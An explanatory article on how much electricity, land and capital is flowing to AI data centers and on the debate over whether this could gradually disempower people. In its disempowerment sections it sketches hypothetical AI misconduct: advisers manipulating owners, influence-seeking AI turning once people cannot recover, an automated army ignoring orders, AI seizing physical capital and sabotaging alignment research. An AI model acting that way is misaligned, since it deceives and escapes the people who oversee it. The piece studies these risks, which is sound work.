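# How fast societies are giving energy, land and computing power to AI, and whether they could take them back

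## What is being given to AI, and how the speed is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized computers, and companies are now building so many of them that the electricity they use shows up in national statistics. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reported that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, and expected that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. The companies are buying chips, buildings and power equipment. They are also taking up land, electricity and grid connections that other people might have used.

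Resources go to AI through many separate decisions rather than a single program. A board approves a budget, a bank lends, a utility agrees to run a power line, or a county changes its zoning. Each of these is an allocation, meaning a decision by an owner, buyer, utility or government to devote a resource to AI rather than to something else. Some writers on AI risk think that enough ordinary allocations could move power from people to AI without AI ever seizing it. This is part of a wider hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment. Others answer that people keep control of the machines they build and own. The disagreement is partly about concepts, but much of it is about quantities, which are easy to misread.

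### What a data center needs

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, much of it for ordinary services such as email, payments and video. An AI-focused data center is designed mainly around chips for training AI models (the long calculation that produces a model) and running them afterwards.

The chips determine how much power and cooling an AI data center needs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a data center without AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Nearly all of the AI rack's power becomes heat, which is more than moving air can carry off. A liquid coolant therefore runs through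 metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers release it outdoors. Some chillers do this by evaporating water, which uses it up, while others blow air over coils and can reuse most of the water. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient large data center and over 30% in a less efficient one that a company runs for itself.

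OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres. Epoch AI estimated the cost of construction and equipment at $32 billion, and the building time at around two years with a few thousand workers.

*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for the US Congress, describes three ways for data centers to get electricity. Most developers prefer to buy it from the local utility, like any other customer. Some also sign a contract with a particular power plant, which feeds the grid while the data center draws from it. Others build or buy their own plant to supply the site directly. Data centers have backup generators in all three cases. New power plants and lines typically take several years longer to build than data centers, so a developer that has money, chips and land may still have to wait for power.

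### Who decides, and in what sense freely

Company boards decide on the chips and the buildings, but lenders and bond buyers now also influence how fast they are added, because data center investment has, in the IEA's judgment, outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets.

In the United States, state and local governments typically decide where a data center can be built, though some of the energy infrastructure around it needs federal permits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains. States can also overrule their localities. West Virginia has barred its counties and municipalities from placing any limits on data centers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

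Authority over electricity is the most divided. The local utility reviews each request for a connection, and a state regulator approves the utility's rates. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale market. The largest is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the rules of most such operators, though not those of the main Texas grid. The limits of each body's authority are still disputed. PJM proposed to cut power to large loads (sites that ask for very high power) when the grid ran short, if they lacked matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC rejected most of the proposal in October 2026, partly because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction. *Grid operators file closely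 watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that a month later PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large loads together in a one-year review.

All these decisions are voluntary only in the sense that someone with legal authority over a resource agreed to commit it, and nobody took it by force. Some of these decision-makers had more freedom to refuse than others. A US utility has less than a bank, because it must serve the customers in its territory in return for its monopoly, though it can still demand deposits and make a data center wait for new lines.

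Not everyone who lives with the results had a say in the choice. In the spring of 2026, the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center site over local protests. Residents there elect their commissioners, but a household in Ohio has no vote on a Virginia rezoning, even though it shares a wholesale power market with the data centers of northern Virginia. The think tank ITIF points out that utilities in some regions pay generators according to forecasts of future demand, so projected AI load can raise household bills before anyone has built a data center. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an independent market monitor's finding that the data center build-out contributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in the year to early 2026.

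Data centers have not affected electricity bills the same way everywhere, and for some years they seem to have lowered them. Lawson and colleagues cite research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing that electricity prices generally fell between 2019 and 2025 in the states with the most data center growth, perhaps because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary, but the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) found its vocabulary in at least 18 state bills.

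### From announcement to use

A data center goes from plan to use in roughly six stages. A company announces the project. The developer requests a grid connection and joins the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for one. The developer and the utility then sign a contract. Construction follows, and then the power goes on. Finally, the site fills with working computers and starts to draw substantial power. The early stages overlap with separate steps for land, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie tracks whether a project has applied for zoning, acquired its site and obtained its permits.

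Press reports quote gigawatts from all of these stages, often without naming the stage. For Stargate, the $500 billion project that includes the Abilene site, the figure depends heavily on the stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports 0.6 gigawatts in operation as of April 2026 and more than 9 gigawatts projected by 2029.

The best example is Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Blackwell (2026), who directs the company's data center practice, gave Dominion's figures in a letter to PJM.

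| What the number counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Contracts for an engineering study, July 2025 | 30.1 |
| Contracts to build the connection, July 2025 | 7.1 |
| Contracts for electric service, July 2025 | 9.8 |
| All three kinds of contract | 47.0 |
| Data centers' actual demand at peak, 2025 | 4 |
| Dominion's forecast of data center demand by 2046 | 16.6 |

The contracts bind the customer to very different degrees. To get an engineering study, a developer needs control of a site, a site plan and a $250,000 deposit. The study takes 9 to 12 months, and the developer can withdraw when it ends. Dominion reserves capacity under the construction contract, and a customer who cancels must reimburse whatever Dominion has spent on its behalf. The service agreement comes last, before Dominion installs a meter.

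Dominion forecasts that data center demand in Virginia will rise about fourfold over two decades, not nearly twelvefold, as comparing the 47 gigawatts with the 4 would suggest. Almost two-thirds of the 47 gigawatts is covered only by studies, and nobody is obliged to build it. Even the 9.8 gigawatts under service agreements came to more than twice the peak demand, because, as the IEA notes, operators often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first and install their servers gradually.

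Dominion's contracted data center capacity grew by more than 5 gigawatts, or 11%, in the first half of 2026, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity*. Growth in electricity use should be measured from meter readings, because contracts only record what customers have signed up for. *Data Center Forecasting*, a slide deck on the utility's forecast, shows that metered data center demand rose from 462 megawatts in 2013 to 3,514 in 2024, or about 20% a year.

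Queue totals can also mislead by combining projects that would supply power with projects that would consume it. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, a total that includes data centers as well as wind farms, solar farms and batteries.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the amount drawn over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 8.76 TWh a year. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, so its average draw is roughly one gigawatt.

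Data centers do not run at full power all the time, so their capacity in gigawatts overstates their energy use. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. At full power all year, these sites would use 179 TWh. Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, which works out to between 107 and 143 TWh a year.

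Energy figures for whole countries are estimates too. There are no comprehensive statistics on how much electricity US data centers use. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), probably the most widely cited source, estimates 192 TWh for 2024, based on shipments of computing equipment. Canary Media reported another count of nearly 313 TWh for 2025, which is 63% higher. Most of the gap presumably comes from differences in what the two counts include and how they estimate it, since electricity use is unlikely to have grown that much in one year.

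Data center totals also include ordinary computing, so they overstate AI's electricity use. Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to triple their use by 2030, to 465 TWh according to the trade publication Enlit World. That implies they used about 155 TWh in 2025, or about a third of the total. This share is only a rough proxy for AI's use, since some AI runs in conventional data centers and AI-focused ones can do other work.

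### Shares and doubling times

There are two ways to express how much of a resource goes to AI, and they can differ by a factor of ten. Write $A$ for AI's use of the resource, $T$ for everyone's use, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the start and end of a period. The average share is AI's part of all the use at a given time:

$$\text{average share} = \frac{A_1}{T_1}$$

The marginal share is AI's part of the growth:

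$$\text{marginal share} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{T_1 - T_0}$$

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 3% from the year before, as Changemakr Asia reported from the IEA's mid-year update. All data centers, used here as a proxy for AI, consumed 485 TWh, an average share of 1.7%. Their use grew by 17%, or about 70 TWh, while the world's grew by about 830 TWh, so their share of the growth, the marginal share, was a little over 8%. Fortune (2026) gave the worldwide marginal share as 17%, which the IEA's totals do not support. That figure may instead be the growth rate of data centers' electricity use.

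The gap between data centers' share of electricity use and their share of demand growth is wider in the United States. They use roughly 4.5% of the country's electricity, but researchers expect them to account for more than 40% of the growth in demand over the next five years, according to Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. People tend to cite the higher figure if they find the build-out alarming and the lower one if they find it unremarkable. If data centers keep accounting for 40% of growth, their share of total use will rise towards 40%. With total demand growing 3% a year, that share would rise from 4.5% by about one percentage point a year.

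The marginal share also has a weakness, because it depends on how much electricity other users consume. It can exceed 100% if they cut back while AI grows, and it swings wildly if total use is nearly flat. A high marginal share also does not show that AI left other users with less electricity, because some of the new power plants might not exist without the data centers.

Speed is easiest to grasp as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction $g$ each year, it doubles after $t$ years, where $(1+g)^t = 2$, so

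$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Data center electricity use grew 17% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in 4.4 years. Use at AI-focused sites grew 50%, a rate that would double it in 1.7 years. Growth of 84% a year, somewhat faster than the IEA expected for capital expenditure in 2026, would mean doubling in 1.1 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 130% a year.

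A doubling time holds only while the growth rate stays the same, and one year's rate is a poor guide to the next five years. If electricity use at AI-focused sites kept growing by 50% a year, it would be more than seven times as high in 2030 as in 2025. The IEA projects that it will triple, which means growth of about 25% a year and a doubling time of just over three years. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid equipment are a large part of the reason for the slower growth.

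Whether these allocations could move power away from people depends on four questions. The first is how fast each resource is going to AI. The second is how much of the announced demand is real, since much of it comes from early-stage projects that developers can still abandon. The third is whether people could refuse the next commitment or undo the last one, and what they would lose by doing so. The fourth and hardest is who controls these resources once people have devoted them to AI, since a company can fill a building with AI and still own the building and the chips and be able to shut the AI off.

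## The view that ordinary investment can transfer power to AI

Most writers who fear gradual disempowerment accept that people will go on owning the data centers, at least at first, but doubt that ownership will keep anyone in charge. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave an early version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagined investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded when they have changed nothing.

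Christiano's explanation is that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but it has no such test for whether electing her would bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than a human staff could. Another of Christiano's examples is that it is easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. In his account, companies would get better at making profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would get better at reducing complaints, partly by suppressing them.

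People could correct the measures for a while. Eventually correcting them would also become too complicated, and people would have to leave it to AI systems trained on measures of their own. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, so they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of the essay describes a less gradual transfer of power. In it, some AI systems come to seek influence. They behave well as long as that helps them gain it, and stop behaving well when a war or disaster leaves people unable to recover. An automated army might ignore its generals' orders, for example. Both halves assume that engineers have failed to solve alignment.

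### The argument in six steps

Nearly six years later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dropped that assumption. The six coauthors, who include Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, argue that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
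2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. No economy or state has ever run without people's labor, taxes and consent.
3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Competition rewards the companies and governments that make the switch. Where they already reward things that harm people, AI will deliver those things more effectively.
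5. People's influence over the economy, the state and culture falls together, because a loss in one makes it harder to resist losses in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

This view depends mostly on the idea that being needed protects people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labor has been about 60% for over a century, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Coffee drinkers can rely on finding coffee because they have money, which they have mainly because somebody wants their work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes elsewhere, and producers have less reason to care what coffee drinkers want.

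Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks a coup or an uprising. On this account, states extended schooling and voting rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that publishes research on AI risk, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." This account of history is contestable, and Duvenaud, who calls himself an amateur in the relevant fields, has invited historians and economists to improve on it.

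The argument about culture is the least developed. Practices that ruined a community have tended to die out with it. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems would not be limited in this way, and people who got their news and advice from those systems could absorb these ideas.

On this view, power can pass to AI without anyone wanting it to. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes how this might look to people living through it. The first companies and politicians to rely on AI do well, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Duvenaud gives the example of a hospital that still lets a human surgeon operate when a machine would be safer, which everyone would regard as irresponsible.

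Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose power even if the state made up for jobs lost to AI by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens living on these payments would no longer have the leverage that comes from funding the state, and the state would gain leverage over them. This argument is partly convincing, but retired people in many countries already live largely on state payments, and politicians are notoriously afraid of upsetting them. The difference, presumably, is that those countries still need everyone else's work.

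### Money, revenue and land

Investors put capital where they expect the best return, and AI could change where that is. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that living standards rose for two and a half centuries because workers were scarce while machines were easy to add. AI would make labor easy to add too, since adding more would mean starting up another server farm. Money that once paid for universities and training would then go to chips and power. Kulveit and colleagues expect this shift to begin before AI can do the work, as companies and students stop investing in skills they think AI will take over. That money would go to AI instead, speeding up the replacement.

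The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models a possible endpoint of this process, an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. People might still earn wages, but labor's share of GDP falls toward zero.

Markets would not necessarily correct a drift toward machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that use AI to help produce and promote more AI. It identifies a new threat, which is that machines that skew production in favor of machines can displace machines that simply produce efficiently. Few papers have tried to derive this worry from a formal model of profit-maximizing firms.

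Governments could come to depend on AI as well. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tax their citizens lightly or not at all. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) expect a state that lives on taxing AI to lose interest in its citizens in the same way. They want governments to act before that happens by adding a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which companies bill for AI use. But a state that lived on token taxes would also be living on AI revenue.

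Norway, the standard counterexample, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may protect a country if they exist before the money arrives, which would make the comparison with oil states less worrying for established democracies. But Norway's government still needed its citizens to work and serve in the army, and the hypothesis is about governments that would not need them for either.

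Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of the economy and their say in it shrink, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which one region after another covers its farmland with solar panels for machines because that pays better than growing food.

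In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said he expects a long comfortable period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy doubles repeatedly, until some basic resource runs short. He has no strong view on whether that resource would be land or power. A worldwide electricity shortage of this kind looks fairly distant. Data centers' electricity use would have to double almost six times to match the whole world's 2025 consumption. That would take about 26 years at data centers' 2025 growth rate of 17%, and supply would be growing too. Particular grids can run short much sooner, which is why PJM wanted to be able to cut off large loads.

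### From a power line to a weaker public say

A hypothetical American utility can illustrate the steps from investment to a loss of public influence, though no single real case includes all of them.

US electricity demand was flat for two decades until data centers began to raise it, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). When a developer asks for several hundred megawatts, a utility that previously had little reason to build adds a substation, new lines and perhaps a gas plant. The state regulator lets the utility recover the cost from its customers over several decades. The data center pays much of the bill, but if it closed early, households and other businesses might have to pay the remaining cost. The utility and the regulator therefore both have a reason to keep it open.

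That gives the data center's owner bargaining power. *The Problem of Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns on the issue, argues that data centers can negotiate preferential deals with utilities and crowd other industries off the grid. The institute also reports that Crook County, Oregon, where Meta and Apple have data centers, gave up $29 million in 2024 through property tax exemptions for companies. Meta had donated roughly $2 million to the county's school district over the previous decade. Crook County is almost the opposite of an oil state, since it is giving up revenue rather than living on it, but its case suggests that a local government can be in a weak position even when the company needs its land.

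The scenario so far requires no advance in AI and resembles what happened in towns that depended on one mill or mine. Now suppose AI advances enough to take over much of the paid work in the state. Irwin and colleagues note that taxes on labor are the largest source of government revenue, so the treasury would lose income just as more people needed help. The legislature would turn to taxing AI companies, and each new data center would help to balance the budget.

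Residents who then demanded a moratorium (a legal pause on new projects) would be asking legislators to cut the revenue that paid for their own benefits. Without jobs, they could not strike, and their leaving would barely affect the treasury. They could still vote, but refusing the next data center would cost them far more than it does today. The companies would also have more money to spend on persuading them.

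Even at this point, the power has gone to companies that people own and run. It reaches AI only if managers and officials hand their decisions over to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because rivals who did so would decide better and faster, and they doubt that people could oversee AI labor on such a scale. Anyone who thinks owners would keep real control will reject the argument at this step.

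People could also interrupt this process earlier, at several points. If technology companies honor the White House pledge to pay for their own power generation and grid upgrades, other customers will lose much less when a data center closes.

### Why property might not protect people

Korinek (2021) argues that once machines can replace workers, the gains will go in the long run to the owners of land and energy, because these are the main things that nobody can make more of. This seems to be a reason for optimism, since people own the land and the power plants, and those who own something could live on the rents. But the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can, a ruling caste could lock in its position and have less incentive to care about everyone else.

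Duvenaud doubts that even the people who own the AI systems would be safe. Wiblin objected that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, who end up richer than ever. Duvenaud replied by pointing to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. In Duvenaud's scenario, a small group of people nominally owns a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but they produce nothing in it and don't decide how it runs. Everyone else might see a family that kept an acre to itself as decadent, when the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story, since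 it might take very few resources to keep respecting people's property.

Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) argues that a property right is often a row in a database that a state or company runs, and has value because the state is able and willing to enforce it. Economists usually take that enforcement for granted. If AI systems come to do the monitoring and policing, an owner's claim will depend on those systems' willingness to uphold it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) allows for a more direct takeover, in which capable AI disregards human property rights and seizes all physical capital, perhaps after a conflict over energy, land or minerals.

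*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) sets out the economics in more detail and assumes peace and the rule of law throughout. Millidge starts from the same aristocrats, who held most of the capital just when industry needed huge amounts of it, but were minor players within one or two centuries. One reason was that the main form of wealth changed from farmland to factories and railways, which paid far better. AI might do the same to today's assets. People cannot simply buy a share of everything, because most growth goes to new firms, and no index fund holds all of those.

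Landlords could once take nearly all of a tenant's surplus because they knew what a field would yield. They did not know what a factory would earn, so industrialists kept most of the gain. Millidge expects independent AI systems to benefit from people's ignorance in the same way and build up their own capital.

Growth would then dilute people's holdings. If even 1% of new value leaks to AI in each round of growth, the AI systems reinvest it and people's share shrinks round after round. Millidge concludes that people could keep hold of a fast-growing economy only by capturing all of the new value. For small leaks the arithmetic is kinder than that. Suppose people start with all the capital, everyone earns the same rate of return and reinvests it continuously, and a fraction $\ell$ of the return on people's capital leaks to AI. Once total capital has grown by a factor $G$, people's share of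 it is

$$s = G^{-\ell}$$

People would still own 93% of an economy a thousand times as large if the leak were 1%, but only about 3% if it were 50%. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which points to the lower figure, but the rest goes to other people. AI systems cannot legally own anything at present, so the leak to them is close to zero. How much people would keep depends on whether that changes.

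Millidge's last argument, which doesn't depend on a leak, is that people could lose practical control of companies well before they lost ownership, as Christiano's investors do. Shareholders already have trouble controlling the managers of companies they own, because managers know more and each shareholder has money in many firms. AI managers would be faster and perhaps smarter, so shareholders would have even more trouble controlling them.

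The aristocrats are a less tidy example than either writer suggests. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, and another replied that only a tiny fraction of the old landed class still lives on rents. Duvenaud thinks the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, while Millidge thinks many of their descendants live no worse than they would have without industry. These views are all compatible with a steep loss of power, which the analogy is meant to illustrate. One difference from AI is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people, who could own factories, sue and sit in Parliament.

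Millidge expects the transfer of power to AI to take decades or even centuries. He thinks people may live in great abundance during that time, and he expects their political power to outlast their economic power. To prevent the transfer, he would stop anyone from creating AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. He thinks this is feasible because companies gain little from building such agents. A LessWrong reader disagreed, arguing that an agent able to pursue long-term goals is worth more to a business, just as an employee with that ability is.

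### Which premises today's build-out bears on

Today's spending is good evidence about competition and where investors send money. Company boards are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to AI without coercion or a plot, which is how the transfer of power would begin under the hypothesis. The build-out is also evidence of whether AI is already competing with people for electricity and land, and of how far utilities and local governments come to depend on AI projects. Those claims could turn out to be wrong. If officials refuse projects with few consequences for themselves, or if companies abandon their plans when returns disappoint, competition is a weaker force than the argument needs.

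The build-out shows much less about whether institutions still need people. A data center uses the same amount of electricity whether its AI helps a nurse or replaces one. Restrepo's result holds only if computing power can do all economically valuable work, and the comparison with oil states holds only if the government no longer depends on taxing wages. Even Irwin and colleagues, who take disempowerment seriously, set aside an economy in which AI is both the producer and the consumer, because it appears only in the most extreme forecasts. Direct evidence would have to come from wages, tax receipts and records of who makes decisions. Turan is among those trying to build an index of disempowerment.

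*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The premises about replacing people do assume this, though nothing in 2026 suggests that progress is about to stop. The premises about investment and local dependence would still hold if progress paused, because the loans and power lines would remain.

Estimates of the overall risk are little more than informed guesses. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Duvenaud estimated a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, but that figure also covers sudden takeovers by AI. He thinks the most likely path is some gradual disempowerment followed by a sudden takeover.

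*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained how people could lose the means to recover it. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose a rollback and could stop it. Today people still build and run data centers, and a utility can still cut the power.

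## The view that people keep control of what they build

People who doubt that power will pass to AI have different reasons. Some argue from ownership, some from the chance to change course, and some from how slowly new technology usually spreads. A few would welcome the transfer if the AI were good enough. These arguments are mostly independent, so refuting one need not refute the others.

### If owners receive the income

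Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, questions the paper's claim that people would lose economic influence if they lost their wages. The income that used to be wages still has to go to someone, and if AI systems earn nothing, all of it goes to the owners of capital, who are people.

Davidson also doubts that competition would push owners to let AI systems own property. An owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits, and that business is as fast as a rival whose AI keeps them.

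Davidson expects that even if AI systems earned wages, their pay would fall to roughly what it costs to run them. New computing power quickly adds AI workers, and the extra workers drive pay down, much as Thomas Malthus thought population growth kept people poor. An AI that spends everything it earns on renting computers can't save. If some AI systems earned more than their running costs, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

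A tax like this would change the arithmetic of the leak described earlier. Suppose the government taxes all AI income at a rate $\tau$ and pays the proceeds to people, who reinvest them. If a fraction $\ell$ of the return on people's capital leaks to AI, people's share settles at

$$s^{*} = \frac{\tau}{\tau + \ell(1-\tau)}$$

With a 50% leak, a 50% tax would hold people's share at two-thirds, and a 10% tax would hold it at about 18%. Without a tax, the share would keep falling toward zero. The share can't settle below the tax rate, however large the leak, as long as the government keeps collecting the tax and paying it out.

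One commenter on the notes objected that the argument about wages would also prove that companies can never grow, since competition should leave them no surplus either. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close. A related objection was that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business investment. An AI-run company might buy more computers than its owners had any use for and record them as capital expenditure, leaving no wage or profit to tax. Davidson thought this was a distinctive way for the economy to shift toward what AI systems prefer. At present, boards approve capital spending and shareholders can object to it.

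Kulveit replied that taxes, like property, are only as dependable as the state behind them. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its forerunners have collected customs since about the 13th century, and kings once had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The authority is still called "His Majesty's", but the king has lost most of his say over the money. Davidson answered that people's savings already depend completely on the state. That is true, but another commenter pointed out that someone who loses their savings and can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might.

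One reader objected to the example of kings, arguing that they didn't lose power unnoticed. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to those three. On that reading, the history is closer to a violent AI takeover than to a gradual one.

### Power in a few hands

Davidson expects power to concentrate among capital owners, business executives and government officials, possibly without any of them trying to seize it. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he agrees that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they no longer needed. He therefore accepts much of the gradual disempowerment story, but not its conclusion that those few people would lose power too. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though engineers had solved alignment, is about ten times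 less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

His main reason is that very few people would have to cooperate. He counts only dozens in control of the leading AI companies and the dominant countries, the United States and China. They would have AI advisers that could warn them honestly of what was coming, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. He finds it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all end up powerless.

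Kulveit doubts that dozens of people control a superpower. He thinks the person in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. He also asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the institution, officials would end up rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and he expects the state and the citizens to fight that. Davidson asked in reply why officials wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals.

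One of Kulveit's coauthors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. Each leader who accepted would gain an advantage in the meantime, which would put pressure on the others to do the same. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

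The pace of data center construction can't settle this dispute, because companies might build at the same rate in either case. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Elections, antitrust law and wealth taxes are tools for restraining a few overly powerful people, and would do much less about decisions that no person was really making.

### Time to push back

A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but people would see a gradual one happening, and if everyone were losing out, they would all have a strong reason to act. Davidson thinks people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will be able to use AI to help solve it, so he would leave most of the work until then.

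Davidson adds that a slow process would give engineers years to improve alignment with the help of millions of AI systems doing research, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make their successors better aligned. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI rather than gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that stays somewhat misaligned for a long time, and he suspects that this state is unstable. One of Kulveit's coauthors replied that safe systems may perform so much worse that competing firms won't use them. In that case AI would stay misaligned even though engineers knew how to align it.

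Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the argument from correction a basis in sociology. In his August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that the feedback loops described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh all run in one direction, with each loss of influence leading to the next and nothing counteracting them. He thinks this leaves out how people interpret what is happening to them and how they organize in response, both of which sociologists study closely.

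How people interpret events matters because they act on what they believe. If depositors think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organize against it, whether or not AI was the cause. Jedlička points to hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the contract rules on AI that the Writers Guild of America demanded in 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier generations of workers displaced by machines.

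He also expects the outcome to vary from place to place. The European Union's stronger worker protections might absorb some of the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how AI spreads and what people hear about it. These differences make a single worldwide decline in human influence less likely.

The paper's title refers to two kinds of break with the past. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI itself. A social singularity is the point at which people's reaction to the expected threshold is strong enough to redirect how companies and governments develop, use or regulate AI. Ordinary protests and delays don't count. Because people would be reacting to an expectation, the social singularity could come first and even prevent the technological one. The prediction of disempowerment would then have prompted the reaction that made it false.

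This is a good objection to any forecast in which the public just watches, but a weaker reason to expect that people will win. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the early 1830s, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. Some of the mechanisms he describes would also make correction harder. Sunk costs and routines make early choices hard to reverse, and he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs depend on the industry and who would defend its growth. He also acknowledges that disempowerment might continue for a long time before any revolt, that a suppressed revolt could entrench the existing order, and that people could lose control permanently.

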